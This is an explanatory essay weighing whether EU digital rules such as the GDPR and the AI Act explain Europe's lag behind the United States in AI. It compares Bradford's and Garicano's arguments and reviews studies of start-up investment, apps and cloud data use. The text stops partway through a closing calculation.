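# Does regulation explain why Europe lags in AI? The debate among economists and legal scholars

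## The gap between Europe and the United States, and the rules blamed for it

The European Union has about 450 million people, a strong research base and some of the world's strictest rules for technology companies. It has very few of the companies that build leading artificial intelligence (AI). Many investors and politicians conclude that the rules hold European AI back. Economists and legal scholars disagree about whether this is true.

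Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in 2024 that digital regulation is not the cause of the gap. The economist Luis Garicano, a former member of the European Parliament, thinks the rules do real damage. Analysts at Bruegel and CEPS, two Brussels think tanks, give more weight to scarce capital, computing power and energy, and to a market still divided by national borders. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, blamed both regulation and other causes in a September 2024 report, so both sides cite it.

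"Digital regulation" here means privacy, platform, competition and AI law, the rules that target technology companies or strongly affect them. The term excludes labour, bankruptcy and financial law, which may matter just as much. The "AI lag" is how far Europe trails the United States in building AI models, investing in AI, using it, and owning the chips and data centres that run it ("compute").

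### How large is the gap?

On one of these measures the gap is about fifty to one. On another, Europe may be slightly ahead.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable American AI models in 2025, 30 Chinese and two European. The figures come from a database hand-picked by Epoch AI, a research institute, in which models qualify as notable through technical advances, historical significance or high citation counts. One of the European models was French and the other British, so the EU's total was one, and a single extra release would have doubled it. The gap is smaller in a count of developers of very large models. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that 12 developers have trained models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a rough marker of very large models. Seven of the 12 are American and one is European. Tanya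 Nagrath works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank critical of EU technology rules.

The investment figures that best match the EU's borders come from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Venture capital is money that investors put into young, risky companies in return for a share of them. In 2025, AI firms in the United States received $194 billion of it and AI firms in the 27 EU countries received $15.8 billion, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Because the EU has more people, the ratio per head is roughly 16 to 1.

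Stanford HAI uses a different database and a broader category, private investment, and counts the United Kingdom as part of Europe. It puts investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $20.9 billion in Europe, a ratio of about 14 to 1. American investment rose by 160% in a single year and European investment by 7%, which implies that the ratio was less than 6 to 1 in 2024. A few very large deals, including a $40 billion round for OpenAI, accounted for much of the American increase. Because laws change slowly, they don't easily explain a ratio that more than doubled in a year.

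Neither database covers what established companies and governments spend on AI from their own budgets. Both therefore leave out the huge sums spent by the American cloud companies, as well as some European spending. The OECD mentions an experimental estimate that AI-related capital formation in the EU may have reached €294 billion in 2023, about 2.4 times the venture capital that AI firms received worldwide that year.

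Compute is harder to count, because nobody publishes a full register of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release. A chart in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which draws on Epoch and Federal Reserve data, gives the EU less than 5% of the world total and the United States 75%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes roughly 5% for Europe, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. The American total is therefore around 15 times the European one. The gap seems to have been much smaller in December 2020, when EU capacity was about a quarter of the American level, according to the data behind the Federal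 Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026). But it had been less than a tenth at the start of that year, so these early totals were small enough for a few new machines to change the ratio.

These shares mostly describe where chips are, not who owns them. Google has announced plans to spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany between 2026 and 2029. The resulting data centres will raise Europe's share of compute by location but not its share by ownership.

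Europe compares better with the United States on use of AI. According to Stanford HAI, 28.3% of people in the United States use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), which puts the country 24th in the world. Jonathan Dupont and Rafi Pollack-Joyce report in *AI can still be a headwind for the EU economy* (Encompass, October 2026) that working-age adults in the EU already use it more than Americans do. They add that, in Anthropic's data on its own models, use in EU countries resembles use in middle America, while California, New York and Washington DC are pulling further ahead.

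There is less evidence on firms. In the survey that Stanford HAI reports, 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, and China and Europe had the largest increases over the previous year. This does not show that European firms have caught up, because they may have started from a low level. European businesses were slower than American ones to adopt cloud computing and e-commerce, but Dupont and Pollack-Joyce think it much less clear that they are also slower to adopt AI.

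### What the rules require

Four laws come up again and again in this debate.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A company using such data needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. It must collect data for stated purposes and take no more than those purposes require. People can ask to see their data and, in many cases, have the company delete it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law matters for AI because developers train models on text and images that contain a lot of personal data.

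The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of rivals, and it needs a user's consent to combine their data across its services. The first gatekeepers, which the Commission named in September 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company ByteDance. No European AI start-up is close to the size threshold for gatekeepers.

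The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on notices of illegal material and to tell users why they removed a post. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, such as those to elections.

The AI Act is the newest and most complicated of the four. Its duties depend on what an AI system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The next tier covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is disclosure, and most other AI systems are subject to few or no duties.

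The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and on which other companies build products. These providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

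All four laws apply to companies that serve people in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. Nagrath complains that the AI Act falls mainly on American firms, whose chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. The large American developers have so far adapted. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data and that Google and Meta agreed to adopt watermarking tools. Because the same duties apply to everyone, they can explain Europe's lag only if they weigh more heavily on small European entrants than on the foreign companies already ahead of them. That is possible, since compliance has fixed costs and European start-ups usually sell at home first, but it needs evidence.

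### From the 1995 directive to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | The EU adopts the Data Protection Directive, which each member state then writes into national law |
| April 2016 | The EU adopts the GDPR to replace the directive |
| May 2018 | The GDPR begins to apply |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | The Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act enter into force, with most duties still to come |
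| **30 November 2022** | **OpenAI releases ChatGPT** |
| August 2023 | The Digital Services Act begins to bind the largest platforms, and most others follow in February 2024 |
| March 2024 | The first gatekeepers must comply with the Digital Markets Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Draghi delivers his report |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight bans apply |
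| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay and amend the AI Act and, separately, to amend the GDPR |
| 27 July 2026 | The law amending the AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and disclosure rules begin |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban applies, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |

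The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of July 2026, mainly delayed the AI Act's duties. Those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The omnibus also gave companies more room to process sensitive personal data to check their systems for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes.

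It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

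The timing of each law limits how much of the gap it can explain. When ChatGPT came out, the GDPR had applied for four and a half years and the AI Act was still a proposal. The Act's high-risk duties, which critics often describe as its heaviest burden, have never applied to anyone. If the AI Act held back European companies before 2025, it did so through expectations. Founders and investors may have avoided projects that they feared a future law would make expensive. That hypothesis is reasonable but hard to test. The GDPR has a much longer record to study.

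### What Draghi concluded

Draghi wrote *The future of European competitiveness* at the Commission's request. He was mainly concerned that productivity, the value an economy produces per hour of work, has grown more slowly in the EU than in the United States. He attributed most of the difference to technology. Excluding the tech sector, he found, EU productivity growth over the previous twenty years was roughly level with America's. In the previous fifty years, nobody had built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were founded in that period. The pattern appeared to be continuing in AI, as about 70% of the foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) released since 2017 came from the United States.

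Some economists put less weight on the largest technology companies. Dupont and Pollack-Joyce estimate that 13 large American technology companies account for only about a fifth of the gap in labour productivity, though they warn that national accounts do not allow an exact comparison. Their figure does not refute Draghi's, because the tech sector is much larger than 13 companies and a gap in productivity levels is different from a gap in productivity growth. But it suggests that a country can gain a great deal from AI without having a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models of its time.

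The report attributed the lag to several causes. European researchers do good work, but too little of it reaches the market. New companies struggle to find large investors and to expand across the incomplete single market, and energy is expensive. Draghi also criticised inconsistent and restrictive rules, and named both the GDPR and the AI Act as burdens on European AI developers. Critics of digital regulation and people who mainly blame capital markets can therefore both quote the report accurately. It did not estimate how much of the AI lag each cause explains.

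### Three questions that often get merged

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once we separate three questions.

Almost any rule has costs, including digital regulation. Researchers can look for them by comparing companies that a law affects with similar companies that it does not, before and after it takes effect. Finding costs does not establish whether they are large, or whether the benefits to privacy, safety or competition justify them.

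*Is digital regulation the main cause of the AI lag?* This is a much stronger claim, and testing it requires comparing the effect of the rules with the effects of capital, compute, energy and market fragmentation, using the same measure throughout. A study could prove that the GDPR reduced investment and still leave most of a 12 to 1 gap unexplained. The choice of measure also matters, because a cause that explains Europe's shortage of AI companies may not explain how many Europeans use chatbots.

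Establishing whether regulation caused Europe's lag may not settle whether removing the rules would close it. Suppose that privacy law had stopped a European rival to Google from emerging ten years ago. Repealing the law today would not create the profits, engineers and data centres that such a company would have built up since. Conversely, loosening a rule might help European companies catch up even if that rule had little to do with why they fell behind.

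## Bradford's case that digital regulation is not the cause

Bradford was answering an argument that legal scholars first made about internet companies. Anupam Chander, in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), credited permissive American law with much of those companies' success. Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post, and the United States has no general federal privacy law. A young company could therefore host other people's content and make money from their data with little fear of a lawsuit. Chander thought stricter privacy rules had "hobbled" European start-ups.

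Tal Zarsky reached a similar conclusion in *The Privacy-Innovation Conundrum* (2015), which describes an "inescapable linkage" between the strength of privacy laws and innovation in information technology. Zarsky wrote that if the whole world had strictly followed the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon".

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, agrees that Europe is far behind but rejects digital regulation as the explanation. Her more cautious claim is that digital regulation is not the main cause of the gap, which allows that rules sometimes impede innovation. She goes further in *Digital Empires*, a 2025 reply to reviewers of her book of the same name, where she writes that Europe's commitment to digital rights "is not what is holding the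 EU's technological development back". Her evidence supports the cautious claim much better than the bolder one.

### The timing argument

Bradford points out that Europe had few digital rules before 2010 and still produced no Google or Facebook. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected platforms much as Section 230 did. The only other notable digital law was the 1995 privacy directive, which was weaker than the GDPR. The Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation of Google until 2010. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, so if permissive law were enough to create such companies, Europe would have produced some in the same period.

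This is good evidence that Europe had some other problem, but weaker evidence that the rules did no harm. Europe's early rules were lighter than today's but still stricter than America's, and the 1995 directive is the law that Zarsky blamed. Bradford's own list of EU antitrust decisions begins with one against Microsoft in 2004. It is also possible that permissive law is necessary but not sufficient for a company like Google. In that case, Europe could have lacked something else in 1998 and then added strict privacy law as a further obstacle in 2018.

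The timing argument is evidence that the AI Act did not cause Europe's lag in AI, since the Act came after ChatGPT, but it does not rule out the GDPR, which came before. Zarsky raised this point in March 2025 when reviewing Bradford's article for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work. Zarsky predicts that EU privacy law will probably have a significant effect on AI development in Europe, but does not estimate its size. However, the big American platforms already had data centres, researchers and large profits by 2018, when the GDPR took effect, so European developers would probably have started well behind even without it.

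### American companies under European rules

EU law also binds Google, Meta and Microsoft, and nobody thinks they have stopped innovating. The Commission ruled against Google three times between 2017 and 2019. Bradford argues that if European rules were as stifling as critics suggest, the companies most affected by them should show signs of it. She allows that they might have innovated even more without the rules, but adds that few people seem to worry about this.

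The obvious reply is that these companies can afford to comply. America's Fortune 500 companies reportedly spent about $7.8 billion on GDPR compliance by May 2018, or $16 million each on average, which is a trivial sum for Google. A start-up with ten employees would spend far less, but the work could take up a much larger share of its engineers' time. The American giants also grew large at home before most of the EU's rules applied to them, whereas a European start-up has to comply from its first day.

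Bradford accepts much of this. Her article cites early studies of the GDPR's effect on apps and AI start-ups, and in her 2025 reply she says that the law costs smaller companies relatively more and so "inadvertently entrenches the power of the largest tech companies". That concession weakens her argument more than she admits. Google's survival under EU rules is poor evidence that a small European rival would have survived them. Because the largest technology companies are American, a law that entrenches them could also widen the transatlantic gap.

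She also thinks that EU laws are milder than their reputation. Each one requires a compromise among 27 member states, which tends to remove the most extreme proposals. Some critics of the AI Act thought it went too far, while others thought it did not go far enough. Most EU laws also aim to make trade within the EU easier. The GDPR, for example, protects personal data and helps companies move it across borders.

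But a law criticized from both sides can still be expensive to comply with. Compromises can be long, vague and full of exceptions, and a small company without a legal department may find a vague rule harder to deal with than a strict one. Bradford herself says that complexity is often a bigger problem for European companies than strictness. In a review, Zarsky calls three of her arguments insightful, those about timing, American companies, and EU laws that aim to build a common market as well as protect rights, but adds that each "can be countered".

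### Can strict rules produce innovation?

Besides playing down the costs of regulation, Bradford argues that it can lead to innovation. She relies on the Porter hypothesis, which the business scholar Michael Porter proposed for environmental law in 1991. Suppose a new rule bans a factory's old process because it pollutes too much. The firm has to redesign the process, and it may find a method that wastes less energy or a product it can sell to other firms facing the same rule. If those gains exceed the cost of complying, the regulation has left the firm better off.

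Economists have tested several versions of this idea. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes three. In the "narrow" version, regulation changes the direction of innovation without necessarily increasing it. In the "weak" version, regulation prompts some innovation that would not otherwise have happened. In the "strong" version, it makes firms more productive overall. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions, but the strong version, which would do the most for Europe's economy, remains controversial.

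Bradford also borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. "Market innovation" means new products or processes whose benefits a firm can capture through sales. "Social innovation" means benefits such as cleaner air, which the firm cannot charge for directly. A rule might increase social innovation while reducing market innovation, or it might increase both. Bradford counts the privacy and personal autonomy that people gain from the GDPR as social innovation.

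Her main example of a company giving users more privacy while making more money is Apple. In April 2021 it updated the iPhone to ask users whether they wanted apps such as Facebook to track them. Meta disclosed that the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, and its share price fell 26% in February 2022. Apple could still use data from its own devices, and its advertising revenue rose sharply.

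The example shows that privacy can be a selling point. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of EU law because, as Bradford acknowledges, Apple's privacy policy was a deliberate business strategy and not only a response to regulation. Some of Apple's gain also came at the expense of Meta, another American company.

A broader problem with the social innovation argument is that privacy isn't a measure of the AI lag. It is reasonable to count privacy as a benefit when deciding whether the GDPR is worth having, but a law could produce a great deal of social innovation and still leave Europe with fewer models, less investment and less compute.

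Porter's hypothesis has more support outside digital technology. Meyers and de Streel argue that strict chemical safety rules helped European chemical companies as Chinese competition grew, and that climate laws helped Europe's green technology industry. In the 1990s, an EU requirement to use a single mobile phone standard, GSM, helped Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders. These rules mostly rewarded strengths European firms already had. In digital technology, by contrast, the EU has often exported its rules without producing globally competitive companies. For example, the GDPR did not create the thriving European privacy technology industry that lawmakers had hoped for.

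Meyers and de Streel suggest that digital innovation may be harder to steer because it moves faster and comes from unexpected places. OpenAI, for example, was not a global technology leader before ChatGPT. They also warn that very little research has tested the Porter hypothesis on digital rules, so their contrast between sectors rests largely on individual cases.

CERRE discloses that Amazon, Microsoft and Booking.com supported the project or contributed to it, along with several national regulators. Amazon and Microsoft are gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act and have an interest in lighter rules. Meyers and de Streel nonetheless reject general deregulation, list the Digital Markets Act among the laws that could increase innovation, and advise scepticism when large incumbents call for deregulation and younger firms oppose it.

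Bradford thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about how AI rules affect innovation. She reports the Commission's view that common rules give investors certainty and that people will use AI more if they trust it. She also reports the worry that developers might have to retrain models for Europe on smaller datasets, which would make the models worse. It is still too early to judge the AI Act's high-risk duties, because they have been delayed.

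### Bankruptcy and talent

Bradford attributes Europe's lag to four causes other than digital regulation: a divided market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law, and weak recruitment of foreign talent. The first two are also central to the economists' case.

Bankruptcy law matters most when a company is just starting. Venture capitalists usually invest only once an idea is fairly advanced, so founders first rely on their own savings, personal credit and money from family. If the company fails, the founder may go bankrupt too. The consequences then depend on how many years the founder must wait to be released from the remaining debts, and on which possessions creditors cannot take. The OECD found in 2018 that the personal cost of failure, measured mainly in these two ways, was lowest in the United States, Canada and Turkey. It was highest in the Czech Republic, Sweden, Portugal and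 several other European countries.

Harsh bankruptcy rules can deter people from starting a risky company and keep failed founders from trying again. The second effect could be large, since by one estimate 70% of American venture-backed start-ups fail, and in one survey 48% of first-time founders started another company within five years of failing. John Armour, a legal scholar, compared the United States with ten European jurisdictions and concluded that severe personal bankruptcy law reduces the demand for venture capital. American law also makes it relatively easy for a failing company to keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, whereas in much of Europe the company is more likely to be liquidated. The EU adopted a directive in 2019 to bring national laws closer to the American approach, but progress has been slow.

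Studies disagree about whether lenient bankruptcy law encourages entrepreneurship. Bradford cites work in which it sometimes reduced entrepreneurship, and a study of a reform in Finland that found no relationship. The OECD's ranking also gives the explanation only partial support. Turkey is among the most lenient countries but has no technology industry to match America's, while Sweden is among the harshest and produced Spotify, the one European company that Bradford thinks internet users around the world might know. Bankruptcy law may well affect how many Europeans start companies, but it seems less likely to explain why so few of those companies raise billions of dollars for AI.

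Bradford's evidence on talent comes mostly from the United States. Immigrants make up about 14% of the American population, yet a 2018 study found that 55% of the country's billion-dollar companies had an immigrant founder. Another study found that immigrants were 80% more likely than people born there to start a firm. It is harder for Europe to attract such people. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, a 2025 summary of her article, notes that the EU has no unified visa scheme to let skilled foreigners work and move freely among member states. Salaries are also higher in the United States, and European founders often move there to start or expand a business.

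These figures are strong evidence that immigration helped the United States, but working out how much of Europe's shortfall it explains would require similar figures for European companies.

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a discussion paper published by the London School of Economics, compares where the inventors of AI patents live with where the applicant companies are based. Between 2018 and 2022, inventors in the United States working for EU applicants outnumbered inventors in the EU working for US applicants, by the equivalent of 22 to 47 patents a year. Although this seems to contradict the idea of a brain drain, the data record where inventors live, not where they come from. A French researcher who moves to California and joins an American company counts as an American inventor, so the comparison misses the emigrants Bradford is worried about.

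Bradford later added rigid labour markets to her list, in an article for *ProMarket*, a University of Chicago publication. Where it is hard to dismiss employees, she argues, start-ups are more cautious about offering generous salaries and stock options. California refuses to enforce non-compete clauses, which stop people from leaving to join a rival, so engineers there can move freely and take what they know with them. Several EU countries recognise such clauses.

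### Are these causes regulation too?

Bankruptcy, immigration, employment and pension rules are all regulation in the ordinary sense of the word. Does Bradford win partly by definition?

Bradford defines digital regulation as measures that target the digital economy or have "a substantial effect on the way tech companies operate". The second part of the definition covers privacy and competition law, which apply to every industry. But if bankruptcy and labour law matter to technology companies as much as she says, they should qualify too. She leaves them out because her subject is rules that constrain technology companies in order to shape the digital economy. That boundary is defensible, and Meyers and de Streel also separate bankruptcy law and rules on access to capital from what they call regulation. Because of it, though, someone who thinks Europe is over-regulated in general can accept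 most of Bradford's article.

The distinction between digital regulation and other law still matters in practice, because the remedies differ. Repealing the GDPR would not help a bankrupt founder start again. Better bankruptcy law would, and it would not require the EU to give up any privacy protection.

Bradford has since defended the rules on other grounds. *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?* (Barkin and Bradford, 2026) presents the positions the two took in a May debate at Carnegie Europe, a think tank. Bradford called the ability to write laws that reflect Europe's values a core part of sovereignty, and said that Washington was threatening tariffs and the loss of security guarantees if the EU enforced its digital rules. She argued that Europe can resist because many American technology giants earn 20 to 25% of their revenue in the EU. These are reasons to keep the rules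 even if they are costly, but they have no bearing on whether the rules caused the AI lag.

### Putting a number on regulation

Bradford does not estimate how much each of her causes contributes, and says this would not be easy to measure. Tomić and Dragičević try, and attribute about 2% of the gap between EU and American research spending to regulatory stringency, which seems to support her case.

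Their method begins with data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023. They estimate how spending on research and development (R&D), as a share of GDP, varies with six factors: regulatory stringency, public R&D spending, the mix of industries, venture capital, the fragmentation of capital markets and the integration of the wider market. They then divide up the gap between the EU and the United States. In a standard calculation of this kind, the share that belongs to each factor is

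share = (effect of the factor on R&D × difference between the US and the EU on that factor) ÷ total R&D gap.

Regulation's estimated share is 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to 9.7%. Fragmented capital markets account for 51%, industry mix for 48% and public R&D for 34%. The six shares add up to about 155%, so they are not parts of a single whole. Tomić and Dragičević attribute the excess to overlap between the factors.

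The bigger problem is that "regulatory stringency" here means a country's score on the OECD's Product Market Regulation index, which measures how far business rules restrict competition, for example through state ownership, licensing and barriers to entering a profession. The index does not measure how strict privacy or AI law is, so a country could adopt the GDPR and see little change in its score. The result is some evidence against the idea that general business regulation explains Europe's low research spending, but it hardly tests Bradford's claim about digital rules. Total research spending also does not measure the AI lag, since it includes work in fields such as cars and medicines.

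Tomić and Dragičević also report that the R&D gap widened steadily, from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023, without speeding up when any major EU law arrived, but their own averages suggest that almost all of the widening came around and after the start of the GDPR. The gap was 0.80% of GDP in 2015–17, about the same as in 2005, and 1.22% in 2019–22. This timing does not show that the GDPR caused the widening. European research spending rose over the same period, and the gap grew because American spending rose faster.

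Tomić and Dragičević's patent evidence is more relevant. After the GDPR began to apply, patent applications in privacy technology grew by 23% in Europe and 47% in the United States. When they counted only patents with applicants in more than one country or inventors in at least three countries, a common sign of quality, growth was 71% in Europe and 44% in the United States. But a privacy law can be expected to encourage privacy technology, and it could still be harming companies that need large amounts of personal data, including some AI developers.

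For AI, they find that applications to the European Patent Office grew by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States around the time of the AI Act. Growth rates don't show who is ahead, though, and many of the advances behind today's leading models were never patented. In a stricter test, they compare the EU with a weighted mix of similar countries, which represents an EU without the law, and find no statistically significant effect. Both tests date the AI Act to its proposal in April 2021, and the only patents they can use to measure its effect are from that year, when the Act did not yet bind anyone.

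## The case that EU rules hold AI companies back

Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, admits that the "Brussels effect" appealed to him when he sat in the European Parliament. The term is Bradford's name for the way EU rules spread abroad when global companies find it easier to follow them everywhere. Garicano says in an essay for Silicon Continent, the newsletter he writes with Pieter Garicano, that he likes the GDPR as a consumer but objects to what it does to European companies.

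Garicano argues that the GDPR imposes fixed costs, such as legal advice and new procedures, which a small firm has to spread over far fewer customers than a large one. He argues that it also leaves companies with less data. He describes a small Spanish firm, selling to other businesses, whose contact list shrank from 300,000 companies to 15,000 on the day the GDPR began, because it needed explicit consent. Google and Facebook can get consent more easily because they collect data directly from users. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and member states can set their own rules in 15 areas, so a start-up expanding from Spain to Germany may have to comply all over again.

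Garicano thinks the law's limits on how much data companies can use, and for what purposes, fit AI especially badly because developers often can't say in advance which data will be useful, or for what. This legal argument is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of that effect. The measurements he cites are about start-up funding, apps, cloud computing and websites.

### Start-up funding

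The best-known estimate comes from Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*. They collected technology investment deals from January 2014 to April 2019 and used a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, this is

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before).

The subtraction removes anything that affected both places equally, such as a worldwide technology boom. After May 2018, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was larger for companies one would expect the GDPR to hurt most. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports falls of about 31% for ventures that rely more on data and 30.3% for companies up to three years old.

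The method assumes that, without the GDPR, European and American deals would have followed parallel trends. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, a summary by Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) of their own work, shows that the trends were parallel before the EU adopted the law in 2016. But anything else that favoured American start-ups in 2018, such as that year's cut in US corporate tax, would look like an effect of the GDPR. A comparison with other countries, including China, India and Israel, also showed a large fall, which makes a purely American explanation less likely.

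The bigger weakness is that the published estimate covers less than a year under the new law. The fall was steepest in the first six months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how the authorities would enforce the law.

Later work suggests that American investors accounted for much of the decline. Using data up to the end of 2019, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that US investors led 20.63% fewer deals in the EU, relative to deals in American companies. The declines for EU investors were smaller and not statistically significant. US investors also became more likely to join deals led by a European investor, perhaps because a local partner could judge the legal risk better. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the same research, puts the lost American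 investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the decline eased over time.

A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues uses a stricter design. It compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, in both Europe and the United States, which removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally. Funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries. This is good evidence that the GDPR deterred some foreign investors, but weaker evidence that it reduced total funding, because European investors may have replaced some of the money. The data stop in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the headline estimates do not separate AI companies from other technology firms.

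### Apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that more than a third of the available apps disappeared from the store when the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47.2%. They argue that the missing apps would have included some hits, since nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed. They estimate that the loss of new apps would eventually reduce the market's value to consumers by about a third.

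Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had caused much of the drop in apps. It had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The number of apps began to fall sharply in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's App Store had no comparable drop, and Apple had been removing old apps from it for years.

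This is a serious objection to the figure for departures, but a weaker one to the figure for new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Still, the number of new apps was falling on both stores before May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app market may have been maturing, and it is hard to tell which without a comparison group of apps that the GDPR did not affect.

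Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline, we would learn little from the study about the gap between Europe and America. It covers apps from around the world, and its main results don't show whether the law discouraged European developers more than American ones.

### Data storage and website suppliers

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, look more directly at the inputs that AI needs. They used records from a large cloud-computing provider for 2015 to 2021 to compare EU firms with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computation, relative to the American firms.

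Despite those falls, the estimated cost to most firms is small. In a February 2026 revision, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR made data about 22% more expensive to use. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Across all EU firms in those industries, that still adds up to €18.1 billion a year. The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which is consistent with Garicano's argument.

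An AI developer that trains models on personal data probably depends on data far more than the average software firm, so the 0.6% estimate may be much too low for such a developer. The estimate also leaves out multinational companies, any effect on innovation and the benefits of privacy.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg's *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) supports Garicano's claim that the law helps the largest companies. The researchers recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring visits. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They tended to keep the biggest ones, mainly Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

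Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. The recovery doesn't prove the effect was temporary, since the use of suppliers had been growing for years and might otherwise have been even higher. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, so websites may have gone back to old habits once they saw little enforcement. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group and put more trust in the one-week results. Those results concern website suppliers, a market that Google and Facebook already dominated, and not AI.

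### Why Bradford draws a different conclusion

Bradford cites some of the same research and accepts that the GDPR costs small companies relatively more. She disagrees with Garicano partly because she is asking a different question. Comparing Europe before and after May 2018 can show what the law changed, but not why Europe was already far behind by then. Bradford attributes that earlier gap to older and more basic features of the American system. Someone could accept every estimate above and still agree with her that digital regulation is not the main cause.

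They also disagree about benefits. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that Bradford weighs compliance costs against new kinds of innovation and greater consumer trust. Those gains may be real, but the venture studies should already reflect some of them. If the GDPR had quickly made European start-ups more trusted and therefore more profitable, investors would have had a reason to fund more of them. Deals fell instead, so any commercial benefit would have had to arrive later or go to companies that don't raise venture capital.

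### How much of the investment gap could this explain?

Suppose that American AI investment is six times Europe's, roughly the ratio in Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, and that EU rules have cut European investment by 26.1%. Europe then has 73.9% of the investment it would otherwise have had. Undoing the loss would reduce the ratio to

6 × 0.739 ≈ 4.4.

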